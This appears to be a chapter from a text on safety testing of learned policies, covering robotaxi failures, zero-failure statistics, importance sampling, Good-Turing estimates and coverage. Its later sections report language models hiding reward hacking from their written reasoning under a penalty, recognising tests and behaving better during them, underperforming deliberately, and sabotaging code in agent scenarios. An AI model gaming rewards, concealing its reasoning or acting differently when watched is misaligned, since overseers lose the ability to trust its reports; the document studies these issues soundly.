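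If the engineers now retrain the robot with crouching workers, they can add those cases to the regression tests, but the cases no longer count as unseen. To find out whether the robot has learned the rule this time, they will need situations it has not encountered, such as a worker on a ladder or two people carrying a shelf.

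## Constraints discovered after deployment: two robotaxi cases

The warehouse engineers could choose which situations to hold back for testing, but nobody makes that choice on public roads. Two robotaxi companies, Cruise and Waymo, learned of serious faults in their cars only after putting them into service.

The two cases show how people discover, from real events, that a rule is missing or that a known rule fails. They are not evidence about what training on a reward produces, because neither Cruise's nor Waymo's car is a pure reinforcement learning policy, so there is no single reward function in which to look for a gap. In the Cruise car, a machine-learned component predicted where people would walk, but engineers had designed the car's response to a crash. Waymo's software includes designed features that act on predictions of what other road users will do.

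### A car that moved off again

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the lane of an empty Cruise robotaxi, which then hit her too. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The table gives times relative to the Cruise car's impact.

| Seconds | Event |
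|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk against the signal |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane, then stops in the next one because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
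| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her along |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Cruise had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after some crashes, to reduce danger and disruption. Krisher (2023), in *GM's Cruise self-driving unit is recalling all its cars to update software*, reports that the response depended on the type of crash. The software classified this crash as a side collision, so the car pulled over.

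The classification relied on what the software was tracking just before the impact, when the car's body hid much of the pedestrian from its laser sensors. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car stopped when it did because a wheel was slipping against her body. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

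Cruise's engineers would certainly have endorsed a rule against driving off with someone under the car. As with the box in the corner, though, several rules would have prevented this episode:

- after a frontal collision, stay put;
- after any collision, stay put until a remote operator has looked at the scene;
- after any collision, stay put until the system has accounted for everyone nearby, including anyone who may be under the car.

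The rule about frontal collisions would have helped only if the software had recognised the collision as frontal. It would also let a car drive over a cyclist who had fallen beneath it after a genuine side collision. Waiting for an operator avoids both problems, but leaves a car with only a dented door standing in fast traffic. Koopman thinks a brief wait is justified and that no car should move until it is clear where every vulnerable person is.

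The crash seems to fit the definition of an undiscovered constraint, though less neatly than Alice's lava does. Cruise had already made the car's response depend on the type of crash, so somebody knew that pulling over was sometimes wrong, and one could argue that the failure was one of perception and not a missing rule. But the decision to move depended on where the car had been hit, and the car did not have to establish where the person was. The investigators found no hardware or software failure, which suggests that the car was working as designed. Koopman also reports that Cruise staff described the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as an "insane hypothetical", so they are unlikely to have written a test for it.

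The same car had apparently broken a known rule a few seconds earlier. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, but the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the learned component predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. An ordinary test could have caught this, since the rule was in the vehicle code.

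On 7 November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. A software recall can consist of an update and an official notice, without anyone bringing the cars in. *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, quotes Cruise's assurance that an updated car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Like rerunning a failed test after a repair, this does not establish how the update would handle a different crash. Driving gave little further evidence because Cruise had suspended its driverless service and later closed.

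### Stopping for a school bus, then leaving

When a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis often slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on while children were getting on or off.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA. Its software includes features meant to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While the car waited at a school bus, the software could determine that the car might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and then move it out of the way.

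These features had existed for some time, but according to Waymo, the behaviour appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. The new predictions led the system to infer that the car was in the way when it should have stayed where it was. Neither the courtesy feature nor the bus rule was wrong by itself, but the new predictions brought them into conflict.

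The law had already settled which duty comes first, and Waymo had built its cars to stop for school buses. Its engineers had the right rule but had not foreseen the situation in which their software would break it. Cruise's engineers, if asked, would surely have said that a car may not drive off with a person underneath, but it seems that nobody had asked them.

Waymo could have looked for this failure by running each new release through school-bus scenarios with different surrounding traffic, using the law as the test oracle. The oracle would have had to cover the whole wait, because the violation came after the car had stopped. Cruise's testers, by contrast, would have needed to think of both the situation and the rule.

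### Incidents after the fix

Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Waymo detected this through its own monitoring. On the same date, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a bus, then drove around it close to children who were getting off. NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume* (2025) records that the regulator learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October.

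Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. With the fix, the car no longer prioritised clearing the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that in one of them a student was still in the road. GovTech quotes the district's complaint that five of the 19 happened after Waymo assured it, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Those five show that the assurance was premature, but they are weak evidence that the fix failed, because installation had only begun that day and some of the cars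 involved may not have received it yet.

Later incidents are harder to explain this way. Education Week (2026) reported in January that Austin had counted 23 violations and that they had continued after the recall. On 23 January, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, opened its own investigation.

One of the incidents had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle in its direction to stop for a bus. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had stopped correctly before that answer, so no change to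 the courtesy feature could have prevented the incident.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to check whether the recall had solved the problem. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not yet determined whether the fix was adequate or what caused the later incidents, and will examine both.

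Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its performance around school buses and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, adds that the company promised to answer the regulator's questions and welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

Eleven days after the query opened, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo connected the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Drivers' duties in construction zones are well established, so these encounters probably resemble the school-bus incidents more than the Cruise crash.

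### What the road adds to simulation

A test covers only the part of an episode that the tester chose to run. Many searches for crashes count a collision as the failure. If the program ends the episode there, it never reaches the decision, 1.8 seconds after the impact, that did so much further harm in San Francisco. To reproduce the dragging, a simulator would also have to model a body under the car and its effect on the wheels. Engineers who thought to build that would already have been close to discovering the rule.

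Driving on real roads also tests parts of the system outside the driving software, such as remote assistance. In the incident of 12 January, a remote worker in another state gave the wrong answer to a question on a screen. The car would have passed a simulation in which the worker always answered correctly. Engineers can simulate wrong answers once they have seen one, and this incident gives them good reason to.

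On real roads, observers the company did not choose also see how its cars behave. In Austin, cameras mounted on the buses recorded the violations, and the district reported them to the police. These cameras detect violations of a known rule, but witnesses such as the emergency workers and Cruise contractors who arrived at the San Francisco crash can also object to things that no rule covers. The contractors noted that the car had moved after the impact and that there was blood on the ground.

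When a company discovers a constraint this way, the harm has already happened. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A company can therefore drive millions of miles before such a crash occurs, and the crash may injure someone.

### Missing reports and missing denominators

Witnesses reveal a missing rule only if their observations reach someone who can act on them. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the crash, while it was still dragging the pedestrian, but the company first labelled the event a minor collision. Its crisis team had no unambiguous confirmation of the dragging until more than six hours later.

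Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA, due one day and ten days after the crash, omitted the dragging. They described a collision that another driver had started, so a reader would have had no reason to look for a missing rule about what a car should do after a collision. Cruise included the dragging in its 30-day report of 2 November, after California had suspended its permits. Koopman notes that more than 100 people at the company, including its chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time Cruise was briefing regulators and the press.

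The gaps in the school-bus counts are less obvious. Waymo's recall report listed 12 citations, although Austin alone had already documented 19 incidents. Both figures may be right, because an incident may not lead to a citation, and Waymo counted only citations it had linked to one software behaviour. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the regulator's filing lists eight Austin citations and marks the total number of incidents as confidential. Waymo's statement about citations since March is similarly limited, because a car can pass a bus that has no camera or pass one without getting a ticket, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

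It is also unclear when the problem began. Waymo attributes the behaviour to the August release, but its engineers found the cause while studying "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which implies that some cars were passing them before. Atlanta's schools told Education Week that their nine recorded violations dated back to May 2025. Any violations before the release must have had another cause.

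To turn a count of failures into a rate, a tester needs to know how many times the failure could have occurred. NHTSA noted in October 2025 that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, but most of those miles involve no school bus. The useful denominator is the number of times a car met a stopped school bus with its signals on. If Waymo's cars in Austin had met 200 such buses, 19 violations would be a failure rate of almost one in ten, but if they had met 20,000, the rate would be about one in a thousand.

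The same problem affects the finding that most incidents came after the fix. Suppose NHTSA had counted 40 incidents in the nine weeks between the broad release of the faulty software in mid-September and the end of the repair, and 60 in the 50 weeks that followed. Most incidents would have come after the fix, but the weekly average would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.2, or to 1.6 if 12 weeks of summer holiday are left out. The finding therefore shows that violations continued, but it is compatible with a large improvement, or with none if the earlier incidents were better recorded or the later cars met fewer buses.

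Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers also requires the number of violations per encounter for both. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believes the November update made its cars better than people at handling school buses. That may be true, since five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo car on 12 January, but checking it would require those rates.

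Waymo has also cited its overall safety record. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The figure is relevant to overall safety, but it does not measure whether the cars obey the school-bus law, because a violation affects it only if someone is hurt in a crash. None of the violations covered by the recall involved a collision.

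## How much a run of passed tests can prove

If a company's cars have never failed in some situation, that record can set an upper limit on their failure rate there. It doesn't show that the true rate is zero, because the cars may not yet have met a case that makes them fail.

### No failures in n tests

Suppose a policy breaks a rule with probability *p* in each test, independently of the others. It passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a limit at 95% confidence, the tester rejects every value of *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

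(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When *n* is large, this limit is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the policy could still fail 0.3% of the time. One failure among the 1,000 would raise the limit to 0.47%.

If the retrained warehouse robot had passed all 100 of its new draws, it could still have failed in 3% of similar encounters. In a building with 200 such encounters a day, that would be six failures a day.

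The formula assumes that the tester draws the tests at random from the situations the policy will face in use, so it does not apply to cases from a fuzzer. It also assumes that nobody changes the policy after testing.

Krisher reports Cruise's estimate that crashes like the one in San Francisco happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that such crashes are rarer than one in 10 million miles, a company would need to drive 30 million miles without one. To show that they are rarer than one in 100 million, it would need 300 million. A company that had driven 5 million miles would have had a 61% chance of seeing no such crash at the higher rate and a 95% chance at the lower.

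Engineers who know what to test need far less testing. If they simulate 300 collisions that leave a person under the car, and the car stays put every time, they can conclude, again with 95% confidence, that it moves off in fewer than 1% of such collisions. If those collisions happen once in 10 million miles, the car would drag someone less than once in a billion miles. Showing the same thing by driving would take 3 billion miles. But for the simulations to work, the simulator must be accurate, and somebody must have thought of both the situation and the rule that the car must stay put.

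### The classic arguments

Civil aviation has long required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight from its most critical systems. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long it would take to test whether a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. A tester would therefore wait over a million years, on average, to see one copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies.

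Testers normally repair each fault they find, but extrapolating from the improvement can show that meeting a reliability requirement would take impractically long. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend had continued, they would have had to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

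Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a slow system that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use and a test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. Engineers can often speed up tests of learned policies in the same way. In 12 hours, the random tester of Kang and colleagues ran 444,764 tests of a simulated walking robot. If all of them had passed, the upper limit on the failure rate would have been about one in 148,000, though only for the simulated robot.

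Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem by asking what an observer should believe. For someone who starts in complete ignorance of a system and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it survives another *t* hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. An observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 must have more or less believed before the test that the system would run that long without failing.

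The developers' track record could justify some of that belief, but not enough. If a method has produced *n* successful systems out of *n*, and the observer again started out ignorant, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has about an 8% chance of failing.

Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, so confidence has to be built up again after each repair. This warning applies even more to a learned policy, because retraining can change its behaviour in any situation. One of the Super Mario repairs described earlier made the agents less safe overall.

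The best-known application of the zero-failure formula to cars is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND. It calculates that driverless cars must travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more people than human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

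Real cars will sometimes kill people, and estimating how often takes much more driving than showing that the rate is below some limit. To know the death rate to within 20%, the company would have to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the estimates from RAND and others rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The figure of 275 million miles comes from the binomial formula, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

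Fleets have grown since 2016. Waymo's cars were covering two million miles a week in autumn 2025, and at that rate 275 million miles would take about two years and eight months. But the software would change many times in that time, and a single ordinary release started Waymo's trouble with school buses.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, makes a different complaint about Kalra and Paddock. It argues that nobody builds a driverless car without many precautions, so we should ask how far test driving raises the confidence that those precautions already justify. That is fair, but the conclusion then depends much more on the earlier evidence, which is weaker for a neural network trained on a reward that may have gaps than for a design that engineers can inspect.

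### Testing where failures are likely

Testers can lower the cost by choosing difficult cases on purpose and correcting for the choice afterwards. The technique is called importance sampling. If situation *x* has probability P(x) in use and Q(x) in the tests, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σ cᵢ P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

where cᵢ is 1 if test *i* fails and 0 if it passes.

Suppose 1% of a robot's starting positions are hard, and the robot fails from 2% of those and from none of the rest. Its failure rate is one in 5,000, so 1,000 random tests would produce no failures 82% of the time. If the tester instead takes half of the 1,000 tests from the hard positions, about ten will fail. Hard positions are then 50 times as common in the tests as in use, so each failure counts as 1/50 of a failure, and the estimated failure rate is (10/50)/1,000, or one in 5,000.

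The estimate is most vulnerable to failures in positions that the tester took to be easy. Each such failure counts as almost 2, so finding just one would multiply the estimate by about eleven. If the sample contains none, the estimate stays at one in 5,000, with no sign of a problem. A run with no failures at all also proves less than before. Without further assumptions, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/n times the largest weight, or about 0.6% here instead of 0.3%.

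In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) found a way to choose hard test cases when an agent fails too rarely to learn from its failures. They trained a network to predict failures from records of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which failed more often. A typical simulated humanoid in their tests fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes, more than the agent had trained on, for a 95% chance of seeing a fall. A search guided by the predictor needed 33 episodes on average to find one.

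Estimating the rate was harder than finding one example. To estimate it within a factor of three 95% of the time, the method needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for a driving agent.

As Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, this approach depends on the final agent failing in much the same ways as the weaker ones. That is plausible for falls but doubtful for degenerate behaviour that appears only in stronger policies, such as stopping on the highway ramp. The smaller networks' records would have given a predictor no basis for directing tests to the ramp.

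*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. The method adjusts a model's weights until a chosen event becomes common, samples from the altered model, and corrects the results for the change. It estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion on two small models. For the rarest events defined by certain tokens appearing, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The estimates are still rough. When each estimate used 128 samples from the smaller model, 95% of the estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

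An altered model can produce the event in one way but not in others. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) therefore uses importance sampling as a cross-check. Its main estimate extrapolates the failure rate of an amplified model back to the original, assuming that the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) mixes some ordinary draws into the tests so that no single failure can have a very large weight. Uneven weights also make a sample less informative. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), by He, Tian and colleagues, 50 weighted runs of a real robot arm gave about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones.

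Like the search programs described earlier, all these methods need a definition of failure, even though they can handle failures as rare as one in a billion.

### Probably approximately safe

A statement that a policy's failure rate is below some limit ε, with confidence 1 − δ, is known as a probably approximately correct guarantee. The zero-failure limit is the simplest kind. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, extend it to policies that do sometimes fail, and use the result to choose further training:

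1. Run the policy *N* times and label each episode safe or unsafe by a rule fixed in advance.
2. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image of the environment into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it.
3. Draw two boundaries in the space of those numbers, a strict one around states that are very probably safe and a lenient one around states that may be.
4. Continue training from starting positions that lead into the zone between the boundaries, then calculate the limits again.

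The guarantee rests on an existing theorem. If *k* of the *N* episodes are unsafe and the boundary has *m* adjustable parameters, the violation rate is below ε with confidence 1 − δ provided that

C(k+m−1, k) × Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k + m − 1 and C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing *b* things from *a*. With one parameter and no violations, this reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, the zero-failure formula again. For the values in the paper, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, the limit would then be 0.69%. Extra parameters raise it, because a flexible boundary can fit the sample by luck.

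Prashant and Easwaran calculate their results with a shorter formula, which gives a limit of zero in this simplest case. No finite number of tests could justify that limit, so the formula seems to be missing a term and the published limits may be somewhat too low. The table gives their lower and upper limits on the violation rate for a four-legged robot and a pole-balancing task.

| Training | Four-legged robot | Pole balancing |
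|---|---|---|
| First 100,000 episodes | 11% to 41% | 21% to 48% |
| 100,000 more, ordinary | 20% to 45% | 21% to 43% |
| 100,000 more, from the zone between the boundaries | 9% to 18% | 10% to 15% |

The method narrowed the range more than any of the six alternatives tested, but a narrow range can still mean a high failure rate. A robot that breaks its safety rule in somewhere between 9% and 18% of episodes is not safe by most people's standards. The guarantee also assumes that episodes in use resemble those in the sample.

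Prashant and Easwaran label whole episodes instead of single states, so their rule can cover properties like a vehicle's average speed over a stretch of road. They still have to write the rule before the first episode runs.

### Estimating the failures not yet seen

So far, all failures have counted alike. A tester who sorts them into types can also estimate how likely the next failure is to be of a new type. The usual method is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed during the Second World War while breaking the Enigma cipher.

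Suppose the tester has observed *F* failures. Take one of them away and ask whether its type appears among the others. If that type occurred only once, it does not, so this failure would have been a surprise to someone who had seen all the rest. Do this for each failure in turn. The share that would have been surprises is

(number of types seen exactly once) / F

The next failure will follow a long list of others, much as each of these did, so this share estimates the chance that it will be of a new type.

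For example, a walking robot fails in 200 of 10,000 random episodes. It falls forwards 120 times, falls sideways 48 times, gets stuck 26 times, and fails in six other ways once each. Dividing the six types seen only once by the 200 failures gives an estimate that about 3% of further failures will be of types the tester has not seen.

Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) brought this reasoning to software testing by comparing a tester with an ecologist who catches animals and wants to know how many species are still undiscovered. Böhme divides by the number of tests instead of the number of failures. For the robot this gives 6/10,000, a 0.06% chance that the next episode reveals a new type of failure. The two figures are consistent, because 2% of episodes fail and 3% of those failures should be new.

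The tests have to be random here as well. A fuzzer that keeps testing near earlier crashes will find the same types repeatedly, so few types will occur only once. An estimate based on MDPFuzz's driving crashes, which fell into two clusters, would probably have been too optimistic.

### The failures that nobody counts

A more serious problem arises when the tester has no oracle for a type of failure. Suppose the walking robot also kicks things out of its way in 900 of the 10,000 episodes, without falling. No rule forbids this, so all 900 episodes pass. They don't change the number of failures or the number of types seen once, so the estimate remains 3%. When somebody objects and writes the rule, the tester relabels the old episodes and finds 1,100 failures, 82% of them of a type missing from the list.

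More testing would not have helped. The Good–Turing estimate accounts for types of behavior too rare to have appeared yet, but kicking had already appeared 900 times. The zero-failure limit has the same defect. If an agent wedged the box in all 10,000 test runs but always reached its goal, the test would record no failures and the limit would be 0.03%.

A tester can partly avoid this problem by counting behaviours instead of failures. In Böhme's framework, a species can be anything the tester can classify, such as a path through a program's code. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no error has appeared, the chance that the next test discovers a new species is an upper limit on the chance that it exposes an error. This holds as long as an error would show up as a new species.

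Suppose the tester sorts all 10,000 episodes by behaviour and finds 12 behaviours that occur only once. A reviewer watches an example of every behaviour in the set and accepts them all. The tester can then estimate, without any written rule, that the chance of the next episode showing something the reviewer has never considered is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

The estimate is only as reliable as the sorting of behaviours into groups. If the groups ignore what the robot touches, the reviewer may never see a kick. Coarser groups also leave fewer behaviours that occur only once, which lowers the estimate without making the robot safer.

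### What coverage adds

Coverage measures record only how much of a system or scenario the tests have exercised. For ordinary software, this is usually the share of lines or branches of code that the tests have run. For a neural network, it may be the share of artificial neurons that at least one test has activated, and for a scenario, it may be the share of parameter combinations tested.

An engineer could truthfully report 1% or 100% coverage for the same 1,000 random tests, depending on how coverage is defined. Dividing each of the five warehouse parameters into ten intervals gives 100,000 combinations, and the tests reach about 1% of them. But there are only 1,000 ways to pair intervals from two different parameters, and the tests will almost certainly reach all of them.

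High coverage doesn't reliably show that tests are good at finding faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and measured how many planted faults each suite caught (*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, 2014). Larger suites had higher coverage and caught more faults, but among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was only low to moderate. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) found that increasing neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural test inputs.

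Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. If no test has placed the worker within a metre of the robot, the engineers know what to test next, and they don't need an oracle to tell them. They can also record which combinations a person has watched, rather than just a program has passed, and ask the reviewer to watch the others. But coverage can only reveal gaps in the parameters that somebody chose, and none of the five on the warehouse engineers' list described whether the worker was standing up.

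## The case against relying on tests, and the replies

Gaps like the one in the warehouse engineers' list suggest a general argument against testing as a safety method. The argument has a weak conclusion, that passing tests is not enough to show that a learned policy is safe, and a strong one, that passing tests is worthless as evidence. Most of its five premises support only the weak conclusion.

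### Tests show faults, not their absence

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed around 1970 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. There are usually too many cases to try. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and running them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. A policy that reads camera images has far more possible inputs. Dijkstra wanted programmers to structure programs so that they could prove them correct by reasoning about the parts, but a trained network has few parts that anyone can reason about like this.

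Very small worlds are an exception. If a policy always chooses the same action in the same state, and the world has one starting position and no randomness, there is only one possible episode. A single run in the box world can therefore show everything such an agent will ever do there, but a person still has to recognize that the wedged box is a problem.

In larger worlds, the best reply is that engineers rarely need to prove that a fault is absent, only that failures are rare enough. Random tests can put an upper bound on the rate of a known kind of failure. This reply is good when one failure in a thousand is tolerable, but much weaker if the limit is one in a billion.

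### Use differs from testing

The agents that learned to cross a lava lake by a bridge did badly when the bridge moved by one cell. Suppose that a share δ of the situations a policy meets in use is unlike anything in its tests, and that the tests limit its failure rate in familiar situations to *p*. The policy might fail in every unfamiliar situation, so its overall failure rate could be as high as

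(1 − δ)p + δ

After 1,000 random tests without a failure, *p* is 0.3%. If 2% of situations in use are unfamiliar (δ = 2%), the overall limit is 2.3%, and a million tests without a failure would lower it only to 2.0%. The engineers would do better to reduce δ, which they could do by keeping the robot out of aisles with side doors, or by recording unfamiliar situations as they occur and adding them to the tests. But they cannot get the value of δ from the tests and have to estimate it from experience in use.

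A simulator can also be wrong about familiar situations. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, every simulated stopping distance will be too short. Engineers can find this error by repeating some of the tests on a real robot. Errors are harder to find when they come from something the simulator leaves out, such as a remote worker who misidentifies a school bus.

### Training against a test weakens it

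A policy that trains on failed tests may learn to pass those cases without learning the rule. Google reported a related problem in October 2026, after a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a language model's written reasoning, the text that a model produces while working towards an answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run:

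- terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent;
- features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common;
- the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the hacking got worse. If the solution features fairly measure the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Much of the 61% drop must then have another explanation, perhaps that the model wrote less about each hack.

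In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports the view that the penalty caused the change, though two runs are limited evidence when repeated runs can differ so much. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

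One remedy is to keep some tests out of training, but the results become misleading if developers also use those tests to choose between versions of a policy. Suppose they train 20 versions, each of which fails 10% of the time, and try them all on the same 100 reserved cases. If the results are independent, the best version will fail only about five cases on average. The developers will choose it and believe that they have halved the failure rate, even though no version trained on those cases. They need fresh cases for the final measurement. A program can easily generate these from known ranges, but people have to think of new kinds of situation.

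### Some policies can recognise a test

In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, if training rewards good behaviour only where a grader is likely to see it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, it will misbehave in 0.1% of tests and 0.9% of real tasks, so the tests will understate the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of nine. If it were equally likely to classify either kind of task as a test, however, the two rates would be the same. This behaviour therefore invalidates a test only if the model distinguishes tests from real tasks fairly accurately.

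Anthropic's work on the auditing tool Petri found that some models behave differently when they detect a test, and Google now assesses models for both evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. One way to measure awareness is to count how often a model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. The penalty result is a reason to be careful with low counts, since a model can stop mentioning something and still act on it. Some models are also good at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still does this better than any newer model.

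Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from records of real tasks, and they can compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. The problem is also much smaller for simple policies. A walking robot that receives only its joint angles and speeds has little information it could use to recognise a test.

Models that can recognise tests still fail some of them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in leading models that acted as autonomous agents in high-stakes test scenarios, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Such results could also overstate the danger, because a model that thinks the people in a test are not real may do things it would not do to real people.

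### Nobody can write a test for an unimagined rule

A pass/fail test needs a criterion that somebody has thought of, and the same is true of tests for abilities. Cheng points out that when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, nobody knew how well it could control its reasoning, because the benchmark that measures this did not exist yet.

Testers can reply that although pass/fail tests need a criterion in advance, open-ended audits and reviews do not. Testers can generate varied episodes, show them to people and write the rule after somebody objects. These methods still depend on the bad episode reaching a reviewer who can see what is wrong with it.

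### Insufficient or worthless

Passing a test is evidence of safety if a safe policy is more likely to pass than an unsafe one. Suppose a safe policy always passes, and an engineer initially thinks a policy is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If an unsafe policy would pass 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the policy is safe to 83%. If it would pass 90% of the time, the probability rises only to 53%. If it would always pass, the probability stays at 50%.

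Given Dijkstra's premise, a clean test record is weaker evidence of safety, but it is still evidence. A policy that fails once in 10,000 episodes will pass all of 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time, but one that fails once in 100 will almost never do so. Differences between testing and use also weaken the evidence, but they make it worthless only if the unsafe behaviour occurs solely in situations that are absent from the tests.

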